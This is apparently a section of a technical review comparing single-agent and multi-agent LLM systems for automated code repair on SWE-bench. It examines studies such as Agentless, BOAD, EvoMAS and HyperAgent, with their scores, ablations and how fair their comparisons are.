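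Meng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing*, similarly compared seven leading systems on Lite and found that success was more closely related to editing the right lines than to finding the right file. Honeycomb, a commercial agent with simple viewing and editing tools, found the right file in 208 issues, which placed it sixth of the seven, while MarsCode Agent found it in 239. But Honeycomb edited at least one of the right lines in 137 issues, two fewer than MarsCode Agent, and resolved 115 issues to MarsCode Agent's 118.

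This finding is limited evidence that better search causes success. The locations, like those in the table above, come from the final patches, and a correct patch will usually change the same lines as the developers' fix. Line accuracy would then correlate with success even if better search did not cause it. The study also compares seven systems that differ in many other ways.

All four authors worked at ByteDance, which makes the study's top system, MarsCode Agent, and two had helped write the MarsCode Agent paper. The counts come from public results that others can check, but the explanations of why particular systems succeeded or failed rest on the authors' reading of the logs.

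### What running tests contributes

Agentless offers a cleaner measurement. Its developers kept the same 40 candidate patches and changed only the way the program chose among them.

| How the program chose | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 (25.67%) |
| Existing tests, then vote | 81 (27.00%) |
| Existing tests, reproduction test, then vote | 96 (32.00%) |
| Perfect choice whenever any candidate was correct | 126 (42.00%) |

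The reproduction test led to 15 more resolved issues. This gain is probably real, because by the √D / n formula it is more than two standard errors unless the two versions disagreed on over 56 issues, which is unlikely when both choose from the same patches. MAGIS's QA Engineer, which reviews patches without running them, led to two more resolved issues without hints and six more with hints, on the same 300 issues. The comparison is rough because the systems and models differ, but running code seems to have helped at least as much as a second agent's review.

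Using generated tests to choose among patches helped even though many of the tests were wrong. Agentless produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' own fix. A bad test often does no harm, because Agentless ignores any test that every candidate patch fails, but it does harm when the correct patch fails and a wrong one passes.

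Meng and colleagues studied seven systems and found 168 issues that at least one of them resolved. They judged that 24 of these could not have been fixed without reproducing the bug. Most of the 24 had a short description and a code example. For one from SymPy, an algebra library, MarsCode Agent turned the example into a script but couldn't find the cause. It then printed the values of variables at different points in the run until it found where they went wrong.

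Reproducing a bug can also mislead a model. In one Django issue, the development server failed to restart after changes to the file `manage.py`. The issue text pointed fairly directly to the function that lists the files to watch. Agentless, which had no reproduction stage at the time, changed that function and fixed the bug. MarsCode Agent and Honeycomb both reproduced the bug first. According to the study, the output led them away from the issue text, and they changed the wrong code.

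The 24 issues are about 14% of those resolved, and that count comes from reading logs, not from rerunning the systems without reproduction. Gru, a commercial pipeline with no reproduction stage, resolved 107 issues and came third. Reproduction was therefore useful on Lite but not essential.

Stronger models write better scripts. For a later version of the study, *LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing*, Meng, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected scripts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the 500 Verified issues. The output of 76.8% of the scripts changed once the developers' fix was in place. That is a looser standard than Agentless's, because output can change for reasons unrelated to the bug. The share was 80.4% when the issue contained a complete runnable example and 64% when it gave too little information.

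Search tools, test running and repeated attempts don't require separate agent roles. For example, Martinez and Franch found reproduction tests in SWE-agent, in pipelines such as PatchPilot, and in role-split systems such as CodeR and MarsCode Agent.

### What repeated attempts contribute

Language models produce different patches on different attempts, so a system can try several times and submit the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

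1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A system that resolves a fifth of the issues in one attempt would therefore seem to produce a correct patch for about two-thirds of them in five.

Real gains are much smaller because issues differ in difficulty. Suppose that out of 100 issues, a system always solves 10, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 70. One attempt resolves 20 on average. After five attempts, the system has a correct patch for the 10 easy issues and about 19 of the 20 uncertain ones, for a total of 29 instead of 67. The formula is correct for each issue with its own p, but using the average p overestimates the total whenever issues vary in difficulty.

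AutoCodeRover's runs tended to fail on the same issues. It averaged 48 correct Lite patches per run. If its runs had succeeded and failed independently, three of them would have produced a correct patch for about 122 issues, but the actual number was 67. Different systems also tend to fail on the same issues. If the seven systems that Meng and colleagues studied had succeeded and failed independently, together they would have resolved about 283 of the 300 issues, but they resolved 168.

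More attempts don't help much when the issue text leads every attempt to the same wrong answer, and a majority vote would select that answer. In one Django issue, about a command that runs code with Python's `exec` function, the reporter suggested passing an empty dictionary as the second argument. Many tools followed the suggestion and failed. The developers instead passed `globals()`, which gives the code access to names that are already defined.

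Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In another SymPy issue, both Agentless and the agents found the faulty function, but the model's fixes varied between attempts. The agents submitted one patch each, and all were wrong. Agentless generated 42 patches and chose the most common, which was correct.

A system also needs a way to recognize the correct patch, because it can submit only one. Agentless generated at least one correct candidate for 126 issues but submitted a correct one for only 96. It solved 80 issues with four candidates and all the tests, slightly more than the 77 it solved with 40 candidates and a majority vote. More candidates helped little without a good selector, and going beyond about 40 added nothing, since a few late patches rarely change the majority.

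Selectors can also miss incomplete fixes. One scikit-learn issue needed matching changes in two places about ten lines apart. Many of the tools in the seven-system study changed only one place, and the incomplete fixes passed the tools' own checks.

OpenHands is a later example, with one agent and one backbone model. It solved 60.6% of Verified issues with one attempt and 66.4% when a second model chose among five. That gain of 29 issues took about five times as much repair work. Five independent attempts with a perfect selector would have reached 99%. Leaderboard entries often combine attempts in this way without giving a single-attempt score. W&B Programmer, which led the six Verified systems in the later study by Meng and colleagues, reached 64.6% by running five attempts in parallel and using OpenAI's o1 to break ties, so its score is a poor measure of how good one attempt was.

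### Changing the instructions: SCOPE

A single agent's score can also rise a lot without new tools or a team. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewrites an agent's prompt while the agent works. After an error or a completed step, a model uses the record of the run to write a short guideline, such as a reminder to define every variable before using it. Another model call classifies the guideline as applying only to the current task or also to later ones. The program adds the guideline to the agent's prompt and merges guidelines that overlap or conflict.

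Pei and colleagues tested this on Verified with GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent:

| Version | Resolved rate |
|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 54.2% |
| With reflection after each step | 54.8% |
| With SCOPE | 62.4% |

SCOPE added 8.2 percentage points, or 41 issues, which is about 2.6 standard errors. In the reflection version, the model also commented on its progress after each step, but no guidelines were added to its instructions. That version gained only three issues, so extra model calls alone don't explain SCOPE's gain.

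There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. Some guidelines carry over from one issue to the next, so the agent can learn about Django from earlier Django issues, whereas ordinary SWE-bench runs treat each issue separately. In the paper's main experiments, a task also counts as solved if either of two runs succeeds, and SCOPE uses a different prompt for each run. The SWE-bench appendix doesn't specify whether the same rule applies there. If it does, none of the three scores is comparable with the leaderboard, and part of SCOPE's gain may come from using two different prompts rather than repeating one. On GAIA, a set of general research tasks, the second prompt accounted for 11 points of SCOPE's 24-point gain.

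### Is a separate tester or selector already a role?

A defender of role-splitting could reply that these systems have roles under other names. OpenHands' second model has its own prompt and only judges patches. SCOPE uses separate model calls to write, choose and sort guidelines. ByteDance's later Trae Agent uses a separate agent to choose between patches. If a role is just a separate prompt with a separate job, all of these count as roles, and some of the gains above support role-splitting.

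The 2024 role-split systems also divided the repair itself, with one agent finding the bug and another writing the fix. A checker can work from the finished patch and the issue text, but an editing agent that receives an incomplete diagnosis may write the wrong patch. Evidence that checking helps therefore doesn't show that dividing diagnosis from editing helps. In Agentless, ordinary program code rather than a model does much of the checking, by running the tests and counting the votes.

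RepoFixer, a system in the later study by Meng and colleagues, makes only the second kind of division. Its Searcher agent lists suspicious functions and classes. Its Fixer agent receives that list and the issue text, reproduces the bug, writes the patch and tests it. With the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's two tools, RepoFixer resolved 255 Verified issues (51%). Anthropic's own single agent resolved 245 (49%) with the same model and the same kinds of tools. The prompts differed and a ten-issue gap is well within chance, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a large effect in either direction.

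Agentless also divides the repair into separate prompts, so its results can't show how the same stages would have worked in one continuous history. The model that writes the patch sees only the chosen code, not the search that led to it. Short inputs seem to have helped. When the model chose functions from a list of headings, the selection included the right code for 58.33% of issues, compared with 53.67% when it read the complete files, and the step cost $0.02 instead of $0.15. This supports the argument that GPT-4-era models worked better with less text, a benefit Agentless got without using agents.

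## What happens when the same model is run as one agent and as several?

Agentless and Aider scored about as well as CodeR without using a team of agents, but they differ from CodeR in too many other ways to show what a team adds. Measuring that requires running the same model both as a single agent and as a team. A few groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with much better models than GPT-4.

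### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair comparison gives the single agent and the multi-agent system the same model, tools, issues, token budget and number of attempts. The same model has to do every job, including writing prompts and picking the final patch, because a stronger model in one of those jobs can raise the score by itself. The token budget has to cover planning and hand-offs as well as the repair. If one system can carry lessons from one issue to the next, the other should be able to as well.

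Four studies meet some of these conditions. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared two multi-agent frameworks with five single-agent ones. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran three single agents on the same issues, which shows how much scores vary without added roles. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used programs to search for good teams of agents, then compared the results with single agents and human-designed teams.

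| Comparison | Model | Tools | Issues | Budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin and colleagues, single agents only | Same | Different | Same | Unequal running times | One |
| Yin and colleagues | Same | Different | Same | From under 1 cent to 21 cents per issue | One, except for SE-Agent |
| Xu and colleagues | Same during repair | Same | Same | Nearly equal on Verified; the team used less on newer issues | One |
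| Hu and colleagues, hand-designed teams | Same | Mostly the same | Same | Teams used about four to five times as many tokens, where reported | Several in some teams |
| Hu and colleagues, EvoMAS at a matched budget | Same for the repair agents | Mostly the same | Same, but EvoMAS learns between issues | Equal | Several |

Of the four comparisons, BOAD comes closest to a fair test. Yin and colleagues' is the least fair because differences between the frameworks' tools account for most of the result.

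### How much single agents differ from one another

Bin and colleagues ran SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands once each with two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and Pro. They tested each combination on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite and the 80 tasks of another repair benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench Lite.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Lite, Flash | SWE-bench Lite, Pro | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, Pro |
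|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 58.67% | 58.33% | 76.25% | 77.50% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 55.67% | 55.67% | 58.75% | 56.25% |
| OpenHands | 51.67% | 51.67% | 68.75% | 67.50% |

On SWE-bench Lite with Flash, the best and worst single agents are 7 points apart, or 21 issues. If SWE-agent and OpenHands were equally good, the probability of a split this uneven between them would be about 0.1%, based on paired tests on the individual issues, corrected for the number of comparisons. SWE-agent's nine-issue lead over mini-SWE-agent could easily be luck. Switching between Flash and Pro never changed a score by more than 2.5 points, so the choice of scaffold mattered more here than which of these two models was used.

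The agents don't always rank in the same order, so a scaffold that suits one model or set of issues may not suit another. OpenHands beats mini-SWE-agent on the smaller benchmark but loses to it on SWE-bench Lite. In published scores that Xu and colleagues collected, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 leads SWE-agent with the same model by 70.4% to 66.8% on Verified.

One task from RuboCop, a program that checks Ruby code, shows how the agents can differ. The fix had to leave ordinary uses of the lowercase text `nul` alone. Despite that requirement, mini-SWE-agent changed both the program and an existing test. OpenHands exempted every argument passed to a method, which was far too broad. SWE-agent made the distinction the issue required and passed the hidden tests. All three ran on Flash, and none had a separate agent for locating or testing.

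Seven points is therefore a useful threshold for judging claims about roles on Lite. If a team leads another group's single agent by less than that, a different single agent might have done as well. CodeR's lead over SWE-agent, about 10 points, is above the threshold. But Agentless, which had no team, led SWE-agent by nearly 14 points with GPT-4o, so the gap between scaffolds without teams could be even larger than CodeR's lead in 2024.

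The yardstick is too strict for an experiment that only adds roles to one scaffold, where the main worry is that any difference in scores is due to chance. The added roles could have caused a three-point gain in such an experiment, although a developer might gain more by switching to a different single agent.

### General-purpose teams did badly, but mostly for another reason

Yin and colleagues ran seven frameworks with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a limit of 100 steps per task. They classed AgentOrchestra and OWL as multi-agent systems and the other five as single-agent systems. They tested the frameworks on SWE-bench Lite and on two other tasks, writing software from 1,200 short descriptions and finding faults in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Results from these other two tasks are only indirect evidence about repairing code.

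| Framework | Type | Software quality, 0 to 1 | Contract faults found | Lite issues resolved | Cost on Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Several agents | 0.36 | 44% | 10 (3%) | $64.05 |
| OWL | Several agents | 0.36 | 57% | 31 (10%) | $2.49 |
| GPTswarm | Single agent | 0.45 | 78% | 15 (5%) | $2.13 |
| SE-Agent, first pass | Single agent | 0.46 | 72% | 142 (47%) | $27.78 |
| OpenHands | Single agent | 0.47 | 59% | 146 (49%) | $54.48 |
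| Trae | Single agent | 0.40 | 62% | 154 (51%) | $15.53 |
| SWE-agent | Single agent | 0.39 | 76% | 159 (53%) | $42.16 |

The multi-agent systems did worse on all three tasks. In software writing, AgentOrchestra's programs covered more of the requirements than any other system's, with a completeness score of 0.86 against 0.60 for OpenHands, but they ran much less reliably, scoring 0.55 against 1.00. The quality score is the product of these two scores and a third that measures how well the code matches the description.

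Yin and colleagues blame the overhead of coordination. In their account, messages from all the other agents overload a planning agent, which then makes bad decisions. The extra messages can also overflow the model's context window, causing information to be lost. Errors spread because one agent accepts another's false statement without checking it.

The paper's repair data fit this explanation poorly. AgentOrchestra's planning agent used 66% of the system's tokens, and 45% of its steps were corrections, which looks inefficient. But OpenHands made more corrections per issue (25 against 21) and resolved 146 issues, and OWL averaged only one correction per issue. The paper also describes multi-agent systems as taking nearly twice as many steps on repair as single agents, yet AgentOrchestra averaged 47 and OWL 65, while SWE-agent took 67 and Trae 78. SWE-agent also read about five times as many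 input tokens as AgentOrchestra over the 300 issues, so an excess of messages probably doesn't explain AgentOrchestra's low score.

A simpler cause in the same paper is that AgentOrchestra, OWL and GPTswarm have no tool for producing patches, so the model had to write them itself and often got the format wrong. MAGIS got most of its gain over plain GPT-4 by avoiding this problem. GPTswarm is a single agent and resolved only 5% of the issues, so having one agent didn't help when the tool was missing. It also ran for only three rounds per issue, which probably also lowered its score.

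Neither team is much like CodeR. For repair, AgentOrchestra had a planning agent, an analysis agent and a research agent, but no agent assigned to edit or test. Yin and colleagues adapted the repair prompt from SWE-agent's, which probably suited SWE-agent best. The large gap on Lite is very weak evidence that splitting roles hurts. Their more modest conclusion, that a specialized tool helps more than an additional agent, fits their data well.

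If you leave out GPTswarm and count only SE-Agent's first pass, the single agents in this study scored within 6 points of one another on Lite, close to the 7-point spread that Bin and colleagues found with a later model. A single agent can also gain from trying again. SE-Agent summarizes its earlier runs before each new pass, and its total rose from 142 issues to 161 over three passes, at almost four times the cost.

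### BOAD: sub-agents that a program chose

Some developers still argue for roles by comparison with human teams. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, object that most repair systems treat an issue as a single job or a fixed pipeline, whereas people in real teams have separate roles, talk to one another and review each other's work. Their system models repair as the work of an organization. Without a matching single-agent run, a high score for a system like this would be little evidence that its roles help.

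Xu and colleagues also think repair should be divided, but doubt that people know how to divide it. A split that looks sensible to an engineer may not suit a language model. Their method, BOAD, therefore tries many possible sub-agents and keeps the most helpful ones.

All the agents run in SWE-agent's scaffold with the same editing tool and shell. A main agent, the orchestrator, calls a sub-agent as a tool and selects what information to send it. The sub-agent has no access to the orchestrator's history and returns only its result. On the Django login bug, for example, the orchestrator could call a sub-agent to find the faulty code and would get back a location, without the steps of the search.

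The search for good sub-agents goes like this:

1. Claude 4 writes an initial collection of sub-agents, each with its own prompt and a description of the input it needs.
2. In each round, the program may ask for a new sub-agent. The chance of this falls as the collection grows.
3. The program picks three sub-agents, and Claude 4 writes an orchestrator prompt for them.
4. The team attempts 12 practice issues, one from each project in Verified.
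5. Claude 4 reads each run and marks every sub-agent that took part as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0).

The marks address a problem with using the team's success rate, which is that a useless sub-agent can look good if it often works with a strong one. To decide which sub-agents to test next, the program ranks them by

average helpfulness + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the program has already picked that sub-agent. The square root favours sub-agents with few trials. In round 10, a sub-agent with an average of 0.8 from eight trials scores 1.56, and one with an average of 0.5 from two trials scores 2.02. The program tries the less proven one first, in case its early results were unlucky.

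After 20 rounds, Xu and colleagues kept the two most helpful sub-agents. They tested the team on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench-Live, which contains newer issues that models are less likely to have memorized. Every agent ran on Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small open model.

| Version | Verified, 500 issues | Live, 300 issues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent alone | 249 (49.8%) | 37 (12.3%) |
| SWE-agent with an improved prompt | Not reported | 49 (16.3%) |
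| With hand-designed sub-agents | 237 (47.4%) | 42 (14.0%) |
| With sub-agents from an evolutionary search | 230 (46.0%) | 51 (17.0%) |
| With BOAD's two sub-agents | 266 (53.2%) | 60 (20.0%) |

The row for hand-designed sub-agents is the closest thing to a modern test of the 2024 roles, because Xu and colleagues took those roles from earlier systems such as CodeR and MASAI. With the same model and tools, the sub-agents resolved 12 fewer issues than the single agent on Verified and five more on Live. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The test doesn't reproduce CodeR, which also had an enforced plan and a tool for fault localization, but it gives no sign that CodeR's division of labour helps by itself.

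BOAD's own sub-agents did better. On Verified they gained 17 issues, or 3.4 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 13.4%. This gain is uncertain because, by the √D / n formula, 17 issues is more than two standard errors only if the two versions disagreed on 72 issues or fewer. The gain of 23 issues on Live, from 37 to 60, is much more certain. Even if the two versions solved none of the same issues, chance alone would produce a split that uneven at most about 3% of the time.

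The team made these gains with about as many tokens as the single agent on Verified (0.93 million per issue against 0.92 million) and about a quarter fewer on Live (1.13 million against 1.49 million). The longest input to the model was also a quarter shorter on Live, at about 37,000 tokens instead of 49,000. This supports the old argument that dividing the work keeps each agent's history short. These counts leave out the search, which took about 12 hours but has to be run only once.

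But about half of the gain on Live doesn't require sub-agents. After Claude 4 rewrote the single agent's prompt over ten rounds, using the same 12 practice issues, the single agent solved 49 issues, up from 37. The version with sub-agents solved 11 more, which is the best estimate of what separate agents contributed. That difference exceeds two standard errors only if there were 30 or fewer issues that one version solved and the other didn't.

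Results for other team sizes raise a further doubt:

| Number of sub-agents | Live issues resolved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 41 |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as showing that two sub-agents work best, since one can't specialize and larger teams spend too much effort on coordination. That may be right, but apart from the team of two, no version beat the single agent with the improved prompt by more than one issue, and the five sizes average 49.8, almost exactly that single agent's score. A team of two also dropped to 50 when its orchestrator had a general prompt instead of one written for those two sub-agents. These tests used the same 300 issues as the headline result, so if the researchers chose two sub-agents because that size did best in these tests, some of the extra 11 issues are luck.

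Claude 3.7 Sonnet also resolved more Live issues with the two sub-agents than without them, 49 compared with 41. This gain is smaller than the one for the model the sub-agents were chosen for, and a difference of eight issues could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues read the runs in which the single agent and the team had different outcomes. The single agent often wrote very long patches that changed code unrelated to the bug, while the team's patches were short. The team also did better when a fix needed changes in several places, because a sub-agent had searched the whole project before any edits were made. When the team failed, the orchestrator had usually treated a sub-agent's wrong or incomplete answer as correct. Xu and colleagues give no counts for these patterns, but they are plausible reasons why splitting roles could help on some issues and hurt on others.

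### EvoMAS: a new team for every issue

BOAD uses the same team on every issue, while EvoMAS, which Hu and colleagues developed at Amazon Web Services, changes the team as it works. A file lists each team's agents, their prompts, tools and models, and which agent sends its output to which. EvoMAS starts from a pool of other researchers' designs, selects the better ones and combines their files to make new teams.

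For each issue, a separate language model, the meta-model, picks a few teams from the pool and adapts them. Each team attempts the repair. A judge model reads the results and scores each team, with a deduction for tokens and time. The meta-model then creates new teams by changing one kind of component in a single team, such as a prompt or the connections between agents. It can also combine two teams, keeping the connections of one and mixing the prompts, models and tools of both. After a few rounds, usually three, EvoMAS submits the result of the team with the highest score and adds that team to the pool.

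On the Django login bug, a team's tester might check only that a login without a username makes no database query. If the meta-model detected this in the log, it could rewrite the tester's prompt to require the existing login tests too, and the whole team would try again. Neither the meta-model nor the judge is given the hidden tests.

This process is expensive. EvoMAS used about 29 million tokens per issue on Verified, against 2.3 million for a single run of SWE-agent. Comparing those two directly would mostly measure the value of extra attempts, so Hu and colleagues also gave single agents a larger budget:

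| Model | Method | Tokens per issue | Resolved on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One run of a single agent | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single agent in a longer loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 6 runs | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 10 runs | 40 million | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single agent in a longer loop | 31 million | 71.4% |
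| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving the single agent more tokens did not by itself improve its score. Running it ten separate times did, but EvoMAS still scored 4.9 points higher, a difference of about 25 issues, while using fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues averaged their results over three trials, so this gap is less likely to be due to chance than a gap between single runs would be. They conclude that the team's structure produced the gain.

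That conclusion is too strong for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the meta-model and the judge were by default a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. In SWE-agent, Sonnet 4 resolves about twice as many Verified issues as the single agent in this test did. The meta-model chose among the six or ten single-agent runs too, so the comparison is fair with respect to selection. But in EvoMAS it also reads the failed attempts and rewrites the agents' instructions, and it could easily pass on part of a diagnosis that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have reached alone. A fairer comparison would use a single agent whose prompt Sonnet 4 rewrote after every failed run.

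The test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids this problem because the same model designed the teams and did the repairs. Its baseline is also realistic, since the model scored about as high in mini-SWE-agent. A gain of 7.7 points would be the best result for a multi-agent system in any of these comparisons. But there is no best-of-ten result for this model, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best-of-ten scored four points higher than the loop.

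The main text and appendix of *EvoMAS* also report different scores. With Sonnet 4.5, the main text gives 79.1% and the appendix 72.2%, apparently for the same model on the same benchmark. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the appendix figure is the higher one, at 54.0% against 42.7%. If 72.2% is correct, EvoMAS beat the single-agent loop by less than a point, so the 7.7-point gain needs confirmation. The appendix also reports a lead of 4 to 8 points over a majority vote, so EvoMAS may still have some advantage over simple voting.

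EvoMAS scored 63.8% when it could also choose a model for each agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Qwen models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-model instead of Sonnet 4, it scored 56.4%. Hu and colleagues say even this weakest version is far better than every baseline, which they put at 50.2% or less. But their main results also list a score of 56.4% for a single agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B, the best model in that pool. EvoMAS therefore beat that single agent only when the stronger Sonnet 4 was the meta-model.

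Learning between issues may account for more of the gain. The pool grew from 3 teams to 22 over the 500 Verified issues, and the single agents had no such memory. In a test without this memory, EvoMAS scored 40.4%, against 36.6% for a single agent. The test appears, from its scores, to have used a set of reasoning puzzles on which the full system scored 49.1%, so it is indirect evidence about SWE-bench. It still suggests that a team without memory gains a good deal less.

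Another result from the puzzles favours teams. When EvoMAS started with only a single agent in its pool, it reached at most 33.5%, far below its score when it started with multi-agent designs. Improving a single agent's prompt by the same process was clearly not enough to match that score. Hu and colleagues don't report this experiment for SWE-bench, where it would be most useful for judging whether splitting roles helps.

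### Hand-designed teams with three models

Hu and colleagues filled the starting pool by running several existing team designs on SWE-bench, each with the same three models as the single agent. MetaGPT and ChatDev copy the structure of a software company. MetaGPT passes the work from a product manager to an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, while ChatDev passes it from a chief executive to a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. In Peer Review, agents write, review and revise solutions. Majority Vote combines six independent answers, and in Debate six agents argue for three rounds before a moderator decides.

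| Design | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Lite | Verified | Qwen3-235B, Lite | Verified | Qwen3-Coder-480B, Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 23.0% | 33.6% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| MetaGPT | 29.7% | 40.9% | 42.9% | 44.3% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| ChatDev | 20.3% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| Peer Review | 26.0% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 39.4% | 46.1% | 41.2% |
| Majority Vote | 24.1% | 30.3% | 38.0% | 33.8% | 42.8% | 36.5% |
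| Debate | 16.3% | 28.9% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 28.9% | 33.7% |

MetaGPT's results are consistent with roles mainly helping models that do badly alone. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the three models as a single agent, MetaGPT scored about 7 points higher than the single agent on both Lite and Verified. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, the strongest, it scored 1 point lower on Lite and almost 13 points lower on Verified. ChatDev gives its agents similar job titles but scored below the single agent in all six comparisons, so assigning these roles was not enough to raise scores.

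The Verified scores for the Qwen models look unreliable. Verified is normally easier than Lite, and the single agent scores 14 to 16 points higher on it with these models, but Peer Review and Majority Vote score lower. Majority Vote's result is especially odd. An aggregator that picked one of six ordinary single-agent runs at random would score about as well as a single agent, or 56.4% with Qwen3-Coder-480B, but Majority Vote scored 36.5%. Either the aggregator did much worse than a random choice, or good patches got lost or damaged before they reached it. A fault like that could also have lowered the other teams' scores, including MetaGPT's, so the large losses with Qwen don't show that the roles did harm.

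The teams' extra tokens didn't help enough either. On Verified, Peer Review used 8.4 million tokens per issue, Debate 9.8 million and Majority Vote 11.7 million, compared with 2.3 million for the single agent. The published usage figures don't include MetaGPT, so its gain with Claude may partly come from using more tokens.

Hu and colleagues also tested five team designs on tasks other than code repair, and the results give some indirect evidence about when teams help. On the reasoning puzzles, every design beat the single agent with all three models, though in one case by less than half a point. On WorkBench, where an agent has to use office tools such as a calendar or a customer database, four of the five designs did worse than the single agent with every model. The fifth, Majority Vote, did better only with the Qwen models. A puzzle fits in one message, so each agent can see the whole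 problem. Repairing code in a large project is much more like the office tasks, which require a series of actions whose results affect what to do next.

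## What is lost and gained when one agent diagnoses and another patches?

When BOAD's multi-agent system failed, its main agent had usually accepted a wrong or incomplete answer from a sub-agent. A wrong answer is a bad diagnosis, but an incomplete one may be a good diagnosis that lost information in the hand-off. The resolved rate counts both as failures, so it can't show whether a system needs better diagnosis or better communication between agents.

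### How a good diagnosis can lead to a bad patch

In one SymPy issue, `radsimp.py` crashed because it tried to read the first item of an empty tuple. The cause was in `sqrtdenest.py`, which should have checked what it was passing on. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair tool that followed the error message to `radsimp.py` and handled the crash there without fixing the cause.

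A role-split system could produce a similar patch even after a correct diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosing agent traces the empty tuple back to `sqrtdenest.py` and concludes that the calling function must never pass one. Then it sends this message:

> The helper function in `radsimp.py` crashes when it receives an empty tuple.

The message is accurate, but it omits the constraint on the calling function. The editing agent makes the helper return a default value for an empty tuple, reruns the script and sees no crash. The calling function now continues with a made-up value, and the patch probably fails the hidden tests.

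The real tool needed to search further, whereas the imagined system needed a better message. A single agent that had traced the tuple would still have the calling function in its history when it wrote the patch. It might choose the wrong fix anyway, but not for lack of that information. Cognition's argument for shared context predicts this kind of information loss in handoffs, and CodeR runs the same risk when its agents pass reports to each other.

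### How a second agent can correct a bad plan

The opposite happened with Django's `dbshell` command, which opens a database's own command-line program. The task was to make Django pass security settings to `psql`, PostgreSQL's program. The agent doing the repair planned to pass them as command-line arguments, but `psql` reads them from environment variables. A second agent reviewed the plan and pointed out the mistake before the first had written any code.

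Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the reviewer had no extra knowledge from training. A separate prompt limited to the plan may have been enough to elicit the right fact. The model may also have drawn on Django's actual fix from its training data.

A second agent is less useful when the mistake comes from something both agents read. In one scikit-learn issue, the person reporting the bug proposed a detailed but wrong solution. The repair tool followed that proposal to `_set_output.py`, but the bug was in two other files, where the code converted the data too early. A reviewer with the same issue text could easily have approved the same plan.

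### HyperAgent's messages and summaries

*HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which hand-offs carry information in both directions. A Planner makes the main decisions and delegates code search to a Navigator, code changes to an Editor, and bug reproduction and testing to an Executor. Each message has a "Context" field for background and reasons and a "Request" field for instructions. The SymPy constraint would belong in the "Context" field, provided the Planner had that information.

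When the other agent reports back to the Planner, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarizes that agent's log. Some runs ended early because the Planner wrongly concluded that it had solved the issue. Phan and colleagues suggest that messages may have lost details of test results or code locations, but they don't count how often this happened.

HyperAgent's scores were close to those of systems without a team:

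| System | Lite | Verified | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, Full-1 | 26.00% | 33.00% | $1.82 |
| HyperAgent, Full-2 | 25.00% | 31.40% | $2.01 |
| HyperAgent, Lite-1 | 25.33% | 30.20% | $0.45 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.00% | 33.60% | $1.79 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o, early version | 24.30% | 33.20% | $0.34 |

The HyperAgent versions assign different models to the four roles. The best version, Full-1, resolved nine more issues than SWE-agent on Lite and three fewer on Verified, so neither system has a clear lead.

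The ablation is more favourable to separate roles. Phan and colleagues removed one agent at a time and gave its tools to the Planner, then tested each version on 100 Lite issues.

| Version | Full-1 resolved | Full-1 cost | Lite-1 resolved | Lite-1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 27 | $1.79 | 24 | $0.48 |
| No Navigator | 19 | $2.21 | 9 | $1.32 |
| No Editor | 12 | $2.32 | 11 | $1.49 |
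| No Executor | 22 | $1.87 | 16 | $0.76 |

This is a better test than CodeR's ablation because the tools stay in the system. Without the Editor, Full-1 resolved 15 fewer issues, a difference of more than two standard errors even if the two versions resolved none of the same issues. Phan and colleagues attribute the larger losses to context length, because searching and editing take many steps and fill the Planner's history. That fits the 2024 argument for keeping each agent's input short.

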